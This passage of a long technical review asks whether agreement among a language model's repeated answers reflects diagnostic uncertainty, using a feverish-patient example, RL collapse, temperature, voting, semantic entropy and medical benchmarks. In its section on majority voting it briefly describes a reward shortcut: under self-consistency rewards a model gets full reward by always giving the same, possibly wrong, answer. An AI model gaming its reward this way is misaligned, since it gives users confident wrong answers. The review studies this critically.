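The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. They do not give the power for any particular chatbot, because developers choose different values of β and because *Verbalized Sampling* fitted α to the average log-probability per token, not the total for the whole answer. The cancellation also requires raters to score flu and pneumonia equally, which they would not do if they knew that the patient turned out to have pneumonia. *Verbalized Sampling* did not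 test diagnoses.

### Reinforcement learning and the best single guess

Rewarding correct answers can concentrate a model's answers on the leading diagnosis even if the raters are unbiased. Suppose a developer trains a model on many patients like the feverish one and gives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the final diagnosis. If we treat "everything else" as one answer, a model that gives each answer with its true probability gets an average reward of 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.325. A model that always says flu averages 0.45, so the training favours it even though its answers hide the uncertainty.

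*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in general, maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards one outcome. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which counters this pressure but doesn't remove it. In the fever example, the formula above without the typicality term gives flu a probability of 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.85 when β is 0.1. Olmo 3's developers used no such penalty in reinforcement learning.

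Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers, and its entropy fell rapidly. The probabilities of its correct and incorrect responses both rose, and the gap between them narrowed, so its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

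But Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by rewarding the model for keeping its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on competition problems still improved and ended higher than that of the model trained without this reward. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. How strongly the incentive to give one answer affects a model depends on how developers set up the training.

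Reinforcement learning can also change which answer leads. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics solutions in different formats, then applied reinforcement learning. The models quickly settled on a single format. In one run, a model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, but converged on the second, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the initial training data, the model converged on that format instead, and its accuracy fell.

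These formats are ways of writing a solution, so the experiment is only an analogy for diagnosis. It suggests that text frequency influences which answer becomes dominant but doesn't fully determine it. The mix of problems also matters. In the controlled experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning matched each kind of problem to the reasoning method that worked best for it, so training mostly on one kind of problem produced more of the method suited to it. A model trained on ordinary clinic patients might therefore settle on flu for a vague fever, while one trained on difficult published cases might settle on something rarer. No one appears to have run this comparison.

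### Sampling temperature

After training, sampling at a temperature below 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely. The sampling procedure raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the power is 5. The table applies this to the feverish patient, treating each diagnosis as a single token.

| Temperature | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Everything else | Chance that ten samples all say flu |
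|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 28% |

The model and the patient are the same in every row, so the extra agreement at low temperatures is no evidence of flu.

Sharpening also magnifies any error the model learned from text frequency. In the earlier example of distorted text, the model gave flu a probability of 0.56. At a temperature of 0.2, that probability rises to 0.97, and the model answers flu in all ten samples 73% of the time.

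Steps that don't look extreme on their own can compound because their powers multiply. If preference training had already squared the correct probabilities, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 would raise the originals to the tenth power. Flu would then have a probability of 0.98, and all ten samples would agree 84% of the time.

Raising the temperature can't always reverse the collapse that training causes. Jang and colleagues found that on some tasks GPT-4o gave its first choice more than a million times the probability of its second. They calculated that recovering a 70/30 split from such a gap would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. Low temperature also can't explain their unanimous results, because they used a temperature of 1.

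### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once a model has written that the diagnosis is flu, it is almost certain to give "flu" as its answer, so the probability of that final word is a poor measure of how uncertain the diagnosis was at the start.

Reasoning before answering doesn't by itself make separate samples agree. If 45% of the model's attempts at reasoning settle on flu, 45% of its answers will be flu. Reasoning makes the answers too consistent only if it settles on the leading illness more often than that illness's probability warrants. That could happen if the model lists flu, a cold and pneumonia, correctly identifies flu as the most likely, and then answers flu. The written list would show the uncertainty, but an agreement score based only on final answers wouldn't reflect it.

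The evidence does not show that written reasoning is a main cause of the collapse. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their answers varied more than their accuracy justified. The most frequent answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a small lead. In Jang and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its average distance from the requested probabilities only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.43. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of models trained to produce it, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but the variety of answers did not recover. They conclude that the loss of variety comes from what the models learned during training.

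None of these tests involved patients. A model may plausibly select a common diagnosis early and then generate arguments for it, but the tests provide no direct evidence of this.

### Majority voting

Some systems sample several answers and return only the most frequent one. This works well for mathematics, where the most frequent answer is often correct even when its lead is small, and voting removes scattered mistakes. But when a patient's symptoms are ambiguous, the same method discards other diagnoses that are still possible.

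Suppose a model samples the feverish patient's diagnosis with the correct probabilities. A single answer is flu 45% of the time. If the system instead takes a vote among five answers, with ties broken at random, flu wins about 57% of the time, and with 100 answers it wins about 96% of the time. The individual votes still contain the original split, but the system loses that information when it discards the counts. A user who repeats the question sees only the winners, and their agreement mostly reflects how many answers went into each vote. At a temperature of 0.2, five answers are enough for flu to win about 99% of the time.

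Developers can also build voting into training. One form of reinforcement learning works without known correct answers by rewarding a model when its answer matches the majority of its own samples. The model can then get the full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) identifies this shortcut as a cause of collapse and proposes excluding the answer from the training signal, so that the model has to improve its reasoning.

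### Two patients, 500 answers each

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from diagnosis. The researchers gave models descriptions of simulated patients with some symptoms left out, so the remaining information could not settle the diagnosis. For two randomly selected descriptions, they collected 500 answers from each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. One patient had acute viral pharyngitis, a throat infection, and the other had ischaemic heart disease.

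The table shows two measures of entropy, in bits, for the models' direct answers to the incomplete description. Entropy over exact wordings treats every different phrase as a different answer. Entropy over clinical categories first groups the answers by type of illness, so differences in wording don't affect it. Each measure is zero if all 500 answers count as the same.

| Model | Throat infection: wordings | Throat infection: categories | Heart disease: wordings | Heart disease: categories |
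|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.05 | 0 | 1.97 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.53 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Large | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

For the throat infection, three of the five models each gave the same answer, word for word, all 500 times. Any other answer with a probability above about 0.6% would very probably have appeared at least once. In several of the tests where the model couldn't ask the patient further questions, the repeated diagnosis was acute tonsillitis, which was wrong. So a model can give the same diagnosis every time even when the patient's description leaves the diagnosis open.

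For the heart patient, however, the answers from GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini varied substantially, even at the level of categories, so whatever sharpens their answers doesn't sharpen them equally for every patient. We don't have a true posterior for this patient, so we can't tell whether the answers varied enough.

The categories may also hide important differences. Across the full benchmark of 1,034 patients, the models' first answer fell in the correct category in 75% to 84% of cases when they answered directly, but named the exact diagnosis in at most 11%. If one category covered all respiratory infections, a model that alternated between flu, a cold and pneumonia would have a category entropy of zero. Entropy over wordings would instead overstate the variation, because it would count "flu" and "influenza" as different answers.

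Abbasian and colleagues also tested a program that asks the patient about missing symptoms before passing the case to the model. Average category entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.017 bits. Part of that drop could be legitimate, because the patient's answers supply new evidence. But the researchers ran the questioning only once per patient and reused its result for all 500 repetitions, which removed any variation the questioning would have produced. The lower figure therefore measures only how consistently a model expresses a decision the program has already made.

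Two patients are too few to estimate how often models become unanimous, and Abbasian and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory. The analysis also provides little evidence that models prefer common illnesses. Acute viral pharyngitis was among the three diagnoses that made up 68% of the benchmark, so a model that favoured the benchmark's common conditions should have found the right answer more easily. The test did not include the models' base versions or vary post-training or temperature, so it doesn't show which step made the answers agree.

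## What agreement between answers can and cannot measure

Counting how often a model repeats a diagnosis estimates how likely the model is to give that answer. This indicates how uncertain the patient's diagnosis is only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. They are often close enough to be useful on questions with one right answer, but for a vague complaint such as fever, the answers alone can't show whether they are.

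### Agreement and semantic entropy

Using agreement as a sign of confidence goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues had models solve each problem up to 40 times and kept the most common answer. They expected correct solutions to reach the same answer by different routes, and mistakes to lead to different answers. The method needs answers that plainly match or differ, such as numbers.

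Diagnoses are harder to match because one illness can have several names. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy, a measure for such answers that three of the four authors had proposed in 2023. They sample ten answers and use a language model to group those that imply each other. If p is the probability of a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all groups. The full version computes p from token probabilities, and a simpler version uses each group's share of the answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

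In the appendicitis case from Ren and colleagues, five of the 15 answers were gastroenteritis, three described as acute and two as viral. "Acute gastroenteritis" doesn't imply a virus, so under the strict rule these count as different diagnoses and the entropy is 0.86 nats. Merging them, as a doctor might, would lower the entropy to 0.64 nats but leave the agreement score at 0.67, because agreement depends only on the size of the largest group. Agreement is also the same, at 0.5, for a model that splits its answers evenly between flu and a cold (0.69 nats) and one that answers flu half the time and spreads the rest evenly over five other illnesses (1.50 nats).

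Both measures are also imprecise when the sample is small. If all ten answers are flu, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a different answer is still about 26%, because a model that gave another diagnosis that often would produce ten matching answers in about one run in twenty. At the same confidence level, ruling out an alternative with a probability of 15%, such as pneumonia in the fever example, requires 19 matching answers, and ruling out one at 5% requires 59. Ten matching answers give a semantic entropy estimate of exactly zero. Ten answers drawn from the correct fever probabilities would give an estimate of about 1.1 nats on average, below the true value of 1.24.

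More samples solve this problem, but they only improve the estimate of the model's own distribution of answers at the chosen temperature. The 500 identical answers about the patient with a throat infection left little doubt about the model's next answer, but the diagnosis was still uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked the same question again. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because of its training data. Always diagnosing ambiguous symptoms as flu would be one such mistake.

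Within that limit, semantic entropy works fairly well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Farquhar and colleagues counted every kind of wrong answer, including those the models gave consistently, so the models must have made many arbitrary mistakes. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

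### The patient's uncertainty and the model's error

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically when the spread of a model's answers is informative. They compare the model's distribution over answers with the true one and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = entropy of the true distribution + divergence of the model from the true distribution

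The total is the average penalty the model would receive if the answers followed the true distribution. The first part, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, remains even if the model is perfect. The second part, which Tomov and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty, is the model's error. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's true probability to the model's probability, averaged over all answers with the true probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

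Tomov and colleagues reserve the first part for ambiguity that no further question could resolve. A feverish patient's diagnosis isn't ambiguous in that sense, because a doctor can ask about other symptoms or order a test. But the equation holds for any true distribution, so we can use the posterior given only what the patient has reported so far, and the first part is then the diagnostic uncertainty.

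The table applies the equation to the invented feverish patient. The probabilities are for flu, a cold, pneumonia and everything else, and all other values are in nats.

| Model's probabilities, in the same order | Model's entropy | True entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 (correct) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 (reversed) | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.63 | 1.87 |
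| 0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 (sharpened) | 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 2.72 |

A developer who samples answers can estimate only the first column of results. By that measure the sharpened model looks the most reliable, but it has the largest error. The first two models look equally uncertain, although one has the probabilities exactly right and the other ranks them in reverse order.

### When one answer is right

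If a question has only one right answer, the true distribution gives that answer a probability of 1, so the true entropy is zero. The divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case.

High entropy always means a large error. If a model gives four answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.45, so the divergence is at least 0.80 nats.

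Low entropy usually means a small error, provided the model performs well on average. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of at least 0.98 on 80% of questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.02, so the log loss is at least 3.9 nats. If the model's average log loss over all questions is only 0.2 nats, such mistakes can occur on at most about 5.1% of questions, or 6.4% of its confident answers. This limits how common confident errors are, but any particular confident answer could still be wrong.

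Diagnosis arguably fits this case, since a feverish patient usually has one illness and only one diagnosis is right, but the description doesn't reveal which. Over many such patients, even a model with perfect probabilities has an average penalty of 1.24 nats, and the sharpened model's is 2.72. The same calculation with 2.72 nats guarantees only that at least about 30% of the sharpened model's confident answers are right. The actual figure is 45%, the share of these patients who have flu, so the guarantee holds but is too weak to be useful.

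### When several answers are possible

If the true distribution may have any shape, the spread of a model's answers no longer limits its error. Tomov and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible truths for any distribution a model might produce. If the true distribution is identical to the model's, the divergence is zero. But the true distribution could also put all its probability on the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and the divergence is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence in this second case is at least log K.

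The sharpened fever model's error could therefore be anything from zero to 5.3 nats. Agreement, semantic entropy and any more sophisticated score computed from the model's probabilities are the same throughout that range, so none of them can measure the error.

Agreement between sampled answers can also hide diagnostic uncertainty. A model might give flu a probability of 0.98 both for a patient with a positive flu test and for one who reports only a fever. Its sampled answers would look alike in both cases, even though the test nearly settles the diagnosis and a fever alone leaves it open.

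The proof covers only scores computed from one model's answer distribution. A score could also use other models, the model's internal states, or records of how often similar answers were right. Agreement could still be useful in practice. If a model's answers usually vary more when the true diagnosis varies more among patients with the same symptoms, agreement will track diagnostic uncertainty on average, but experiments are needed to test whether models behave this way.

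### An experiment with Wikipedia as the truth

Tomov and colleagues tested their theory on questions with several right answers and a known distribution over those answers. They adapted two existing collections into MAQA\*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA\*, with 2,553. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, for which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They sampled 30 answers per question from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

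They then calculated how often a higher uncertainty score went with a larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range across the six model versions and includes TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for comparison.

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA\* | MAQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
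| Disagreement among the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Small network reading the model's internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

Semantic entropy predicted error well on trivia but barely better than guessing on MAQA\*, where the answers are more evenly distributed than in AmbigQA\*. On the most ambiguous questions, several results fell below 0.5, which means that higher measured uncertainty went with smaller error. The fever table shows how this can happen when the true distribution is widely spread, because a model that varies its answers is then closer to that distribution than one that always gives the same answer.

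Larger models did not solve the problem. Across four sizes of the Gemma 3 base model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any right answer and guess at random, so their high entropy reflects ignorance. Larger models know more of the answers, so the spread of their responses is less related to error.

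Instruction-tuned models had zero entropy on most questions, even those with several right answers, and their average error was larger than that of the base models. This matches the collapse that other researchers found after post-training. This lack of variation can also harm the measure on ordinary trivia, because semantic entropy depends on differences between a model's answers. Its score was 0.91 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned one, although for the Llama model it rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.

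Tomov and colleagues took the "true" distribution from English Wikipedia by counting the passages that support each answer, which is a serious weakness when the results are applied to diagnosis. For the fire triangle they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They argue that the text should define the target because an ideal model would converge on the frequencies in its training text.

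The convention of treating text frequency as the truth does little harm for trivia. In diagnosis, a model that reproduced the distortions of medical writing would have an error of zero, so the method would miss the kind of wrong base rate that could make a model favour the wrong illness. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts in two other text collections and got similar distributions, but this only shows that the collections agree with each other. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the counts.

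A better test would use cases whose true probabilities are known exactly. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating peer review, loan default and an AI system that may be leaking secrets. In each simulation, a fixed rule determines the outcome from a set of factors, but the written description reveals only some of them. Adding up the probabilities over all the hidden combinations that fit a description gives the exact probability of each outcome. For example, a healthcare company in one description has a 12.3% probability of default.

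Dai and colleagues gave 16 models labelled examples to learn from and compared the probabilities the models reported with the exact ones. They did not measure agreement between repeated answers, and none of the situations is medical. But a test of base-rate overfitting needs the true posterior, and a simulated clinic would provide it by generating patients from known base rates and likelihoods, then withholding some symptoms.

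### When the question leaves something out

Questions with several right answers and questions with missing information distort uncertainty scores in opposite directions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates the two effects using 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments loses that detail when the names are replaced with "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked or rewrote every one.

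The study tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The main score for each measure was the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, a tester discards answers from most to least uncertain and records how quickly the accuracy of the remaining answers improves. A score of 1 means the ordering is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than random.

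On questions with several valid answers, uncertainty scores rose even when the model was right. If a model splits its probability equally among N valid answers, each gets only 1/N, which a measure based on probability or agreement counts as a lack of knowledge. On questions with a missing detail, the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Three of the five models never asked what the question meant, and the other two asked at most 3.5% of the time. Instead, the models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer consistently.

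The table shows how well several measures worked in each condition. The last column combines the single-answer questions with the underspecified ones, and any definite answer to an underspecified question counts as wrong. "Consistency" is an answer's average similarity to the other sampled answers, much like an agreement score. "Pairwise similarity" is the average similarity across all pairs of answers.

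| Measure and model | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer plus underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, average of five models | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy, average of five models | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Pairwise similarity, average of five models | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Pairwise similarity, GPT-5.4 | 0.690 | 0.269 | 0.397 |
| Pairwise similarity, GPT-5.6 | 0.623 | 0.180 | 0.202 |
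| Stated confidence, GPT-5.4 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.577 |
| Stated confidence, GPT-5.6 | 0.478 | 0.209 | 0.387 |

Adding underspecified questions lowered the consistency score's performance from 0.511 to 0.358. The decline looks smaller by AUROC, which fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on average across the five models. Consistency therefore still helped somewhat to identify which answers to trust.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 are newer models that reason before answering. OpenAI doesn't expose their token probabilities, so the study could apply only five measures to them, which did not include the consistency score. Pairwise similarity, the closest substitute, lost more of its usefulness on these models than on the older ones. When information was missing, stated confidence remained more useful than similarity, especially for GPT-5.4.

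A description of a patient that mentions only a fever most resembles the underspecified questions. It lacks details that would change the answer, and a doctor would normally ask for them. It is less like the questions with several valid answers, because flu, a cold and pneumonia are not all correct for the same patient. If models respond to this description as they did to the underspecified questions, their answers will agree more than the limited information justifies.

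The comparison isn't exact. The annotators removed enough detail that no interpretation was clearly more likely than another, so any definite answer was arbitrary. With fever, some illnesses are more probable than others, and flu is a reasonable guess that is right for 45% of the invented patients. We therefore can't assume a decline of the same size in diagnosis as in the table. Models also don't always settle on one answer when information is missing. In the test by Abbasian and colleagues, the best-known models gave varied diagnoses for the patient with heart disease.

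Another study of ordinary questions suggests that the spread of answers is a poor way to detect ambiguity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous questions in AmbigQA using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy and the number of different answers each had an AUROC of only 0.54, while a simple classifier using the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73. The internal states contained information about ambiguity that was mostly missing from the model's answers.

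They also found that uncertainty scores predicted errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. One question asked how many levels the video game Pac-Man has, which could mean all 256 or the 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave a 74% probability that the model's answer was wrong. When the predictor also had an estimate of the question's ambiguity, that probability fell to almost zero. This correction requires training on questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous, and sampled answers alone don't provide those labels.

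However, Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang, Yoo and Lee, which introduced the original MAQA questions and found that entropy and consistency remained reliable when questions had several answers. The results probably conflict because, as Tomov and colleagues point out, Yang and colleagues asked the model to list every valid answer at once. A model that knows the full list can repeat it consistently, so variation between lists does suggest missing knowledge. When the model can give only one answer at a time, it has to choose, so variation reflects both missing knowledge and legitimate choice between valid answers. Agreement might therefore be more informative if the model had to produce a whole differential diagnosis each time.

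### Are these methods "just clustering"?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that the mainstream methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Unsupervised clustering groups data by similarity, without correct answers to check the groups against. Semantic entropy explicitly groups answers by meaning. Other methods build a network of similar answers and estimate how many separate groups it contains. Each method measures how tightly the answers cluster, but wrong answers can cluster as tightly as right ones.

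They also show that different methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They used three methods to score a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to a set of science questions, then compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. By their overlap figures, any two methods shared between 15% and 37% of these questions, whereas random selection would give 10%. If all three accurately measured the same uncertainty, they should agree far more often.

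Chen and colleagues argue that a safety measure has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by whether they do. This is their reply to the objection that a score should reflect the model's confidence, so that a low uncertainty score for a confident error is accurate and the fault lies with the model. They also expect the objection that agreement predicts correctness well enough in practice. They reply that easy questions dominate the average results, which can hide failures on the confident errors that matter most. They propose scoring a method separately on the most confident answers, and measuring how many errors it catches while raising almost no false alarms.

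The reply about averages is persuasive, and the proposed tests would suit the fever problem, where the worrying cases are those with high agreement. Calling the methods clustering explains less, because grouping answers by meaning is only a step towards estimating a well-defined quantity, the probability that the model gives each diagnosis. Whether that probability is a good guide to the truth depends on the question and the model, and Tomov and colleagues' results show when it is. The label also makes the methods sound equally unhelpful on all questions, although they work well on questions with one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues had already stated the limit at the centre of the complaint, that agreement misses consistent errors.

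Chen and colleagues also argue that uncertainty has no ground truth, because nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be about a given question. This is true for a single patient, whose final diagnosis doesn't show whether the probability of flu was 45% or 98%. It is less of a problem for groups of patients, whose final diagnoses show directly how often each illness occurs, or for simulations like those of Dai and colleagues.

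Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can expose some of the errors that agreement within one model misses. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) pooled several question sets and selected the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers showed the least uncertainty. In those cases, different models disagreed with each other significantly more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the other models supply information that the first model's distribution doesn't contain. But comparing models can also fail. Models that learned the same distorted frequencies from similar text could all answer flu, and in Tomov and colleagues' experiment, disagreement among three models was no better than guessing on MAQA\*.

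## Tests of agreement as a confidence signal in medicine

If a model's answers vary more when it is wrong, agreement can still help doctors decide which answers to check. Researchers have mostly tested this on exam questions and written cases with one recorded answer, where it usually holds to some extent. They have tested it much less on cases that leave several diagnoses open.

### Cases with one recorded answer

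*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) reviews an earlier study that compared three confidence signals in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model stated when asked, and agreement among 15 sampled answers. The models gave open-ended answers to licensing-exam questions, published hospital cases and cases doctors wrote for the study, and doctors graded the answers. Agreement was the best signal overall, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79. Stated confidence was nearly always too high.

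Calibration depended on how the researchers measured agreement. One method converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the answers were. This method was best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but nearly all its scores fell between 0.8 and 1, so a doctor couldn't read them as probabilities. When GPT-4 counted how many answers matched the most common one, the ranking was slightly worse (0.66 to 0.74), but the scores were closer to the models' accuracy.

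Testoni and Calixto then tested ten open models on 1,810 four-option questions from 11 specialties. They grouped the answers by the option chosen, so different names for one illness couldn't cause false disagreement. Semantic entropy over ten sampled answers did best overall, and it worked for nearly all the models, including one with only 3 billion parameters. The reliability of the scores varied with specialty and question type, which an overall average would hide.

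In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models after registering their analysis plan. They sampled ten answers per question and used the entropy of those answers to predict errors. The AUROC was 0.73 on questions about long patient records and 0.69 on biomedical research questions. It fell to 0.58 on PubMedQA, which tests conclusions from research abstracts, and 0.56 on predicting where emergency patients would go next, such as home or a hospital ward.

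The models' mistakes were more random on some tasks than on others. On the patient records, average agreement was 0.94 for correct answers and 0.77 for incorrect ones. On the emergency cases it was 0.83 and 0.79, so agreement barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Declining to answer the less consistent half of the questions still raised accuracy on the rest by 4.3 percentage points on the emergency cases, compared with 10.2 points on the patient records. Eryılmaz and colleagues recommend using disagreement to pick out answers for review, but not treating agreement as proof that an answer is right.

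None of these tests was designed to measure whether models agree too much when a patient's symptoms are vague. The emergency task may come closest, since where a patient goes can depend on information missing from the record. Agreement was least useful as a confidence signal on that task.

### Adding the patient's information step by step

The benchmark by Ren and colleagues is more relevant to the fever problem because it includes cases with most of the information missing. They took between 171 and 231 cases from each of three sources: DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients; MediTOD, a set of doctor-patient dialogues; and MedQA, a set of questions from which they removed the answer options. Each model gave an open-ended diagnosis after seeing about 1% of a case (one exchange or one sentence), and again after seeing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

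Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods, of which ten used token probabilities, 13 compared repeated answers, and four asked the model to assess itself. The models were Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. For each method, they calculated the average confidence and the accuracy at each of the six levels of information, then correlated the two. A correlation of 1 means that confidence and accuracy rose together in a straight line.

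The table compares plain agreement with stated confidence. The last two columns give the AUROC of the best method that compared repeated answers and of the best method that asked the model to assess itself.

| Model and cases | Agreement: correlation | Stated confidence: correlation | Repeated answers: best AUROC | Self-assessment: best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, DDXPlus | 0.555 | 0.870 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
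| Llama-3.1, MediTOD | 0.285 | 0.895 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.865 | 0.972 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | 0.105 | 0.989 | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | 0.356 | 0.981 | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.834 | 0.989 | 0.667 | 0.642 |

Agreement seems to be a useful confidence signal on MedQA but not on the other two sets, though each correlation rests on only six points. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If we treat the six levels as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation for GPT-4.1's agreement runs from about −0.77 to 0.84 on DDXPlus and from 0.07 to 0.98 on MedQA. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between 0.105 and 0.834 could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1 shows the same pattern, but this adds only a little support because it was tested on the same cases.

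The AUROC figures use individual answers, so they better show whether a score can separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. They show a much smaller difference. The best method based on repeated answers was somewhat worse than self-assessment on DDXPlus and MediTOD and somewhat better on MedQA. The earlier comparison also favoured agreement on exam-style cases like those in MedQA. The table may overstate how well repeated answers perform relative to self-assessment, because it compares the best of up to 13 such methods with the best of at most four kinds of self-assessment.

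A high correlation also wouldn't show that the level of agreement was reasonable. If agreement rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while accuracy rose in proportion from 10% to 60%, the correlation would be 1, even though the model was far too consistent at every stage. To look for base-rate overfitting, we would need to take the cases where the model had seen only 1% of the text and compare the agreement score itself with accuracy.

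Ren and colleagues suggest that agreement did poorly because models favour frequent diseases, but their own results give some reason for doubt. If frequency had made GPT-4.1's answers too uniform, every method of comparing repeated answers would have done poorly. Yet on DDXPlus the correlation was 0.105 for plain agreement, 0.785 for a measure of similar meaning that used the language model BERT, and 0.120 for the same measure with a medical version of BERT. How a method decides that two diagnoses match may therefore matter as much as how uniform the diagnoses are, although each correlation was calculated from six points, so the differences could also be due to chance.

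The datasets differ in other ways too. GPT-4.1 wrote the DDXPlus dialogues from structured data, while the MedQA cases are short reports that examiners wrote to lead to one answer. MedQA has also been public for years, so the models may have seen its questions in training. Ren and colleagues did not test the frequency explanation against any of these alternatives.

Ren and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could be used to decide when to stop questioning a simulated patient. A program that stopped once agreement was high enough reached a diagnosis after 18 utterances on average and was right 30% of the time. With stated confidence, it took 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time. A different threshold could change either result, so this is weak evidence that stated confidence is better. Agreement was steadier. When the researchers added a reworded copy of something already in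 the dialogue, agreement scores for a single case varied by about 24% of their average, compared with 48% for stated confidence.

### When every answer is the same and wrong

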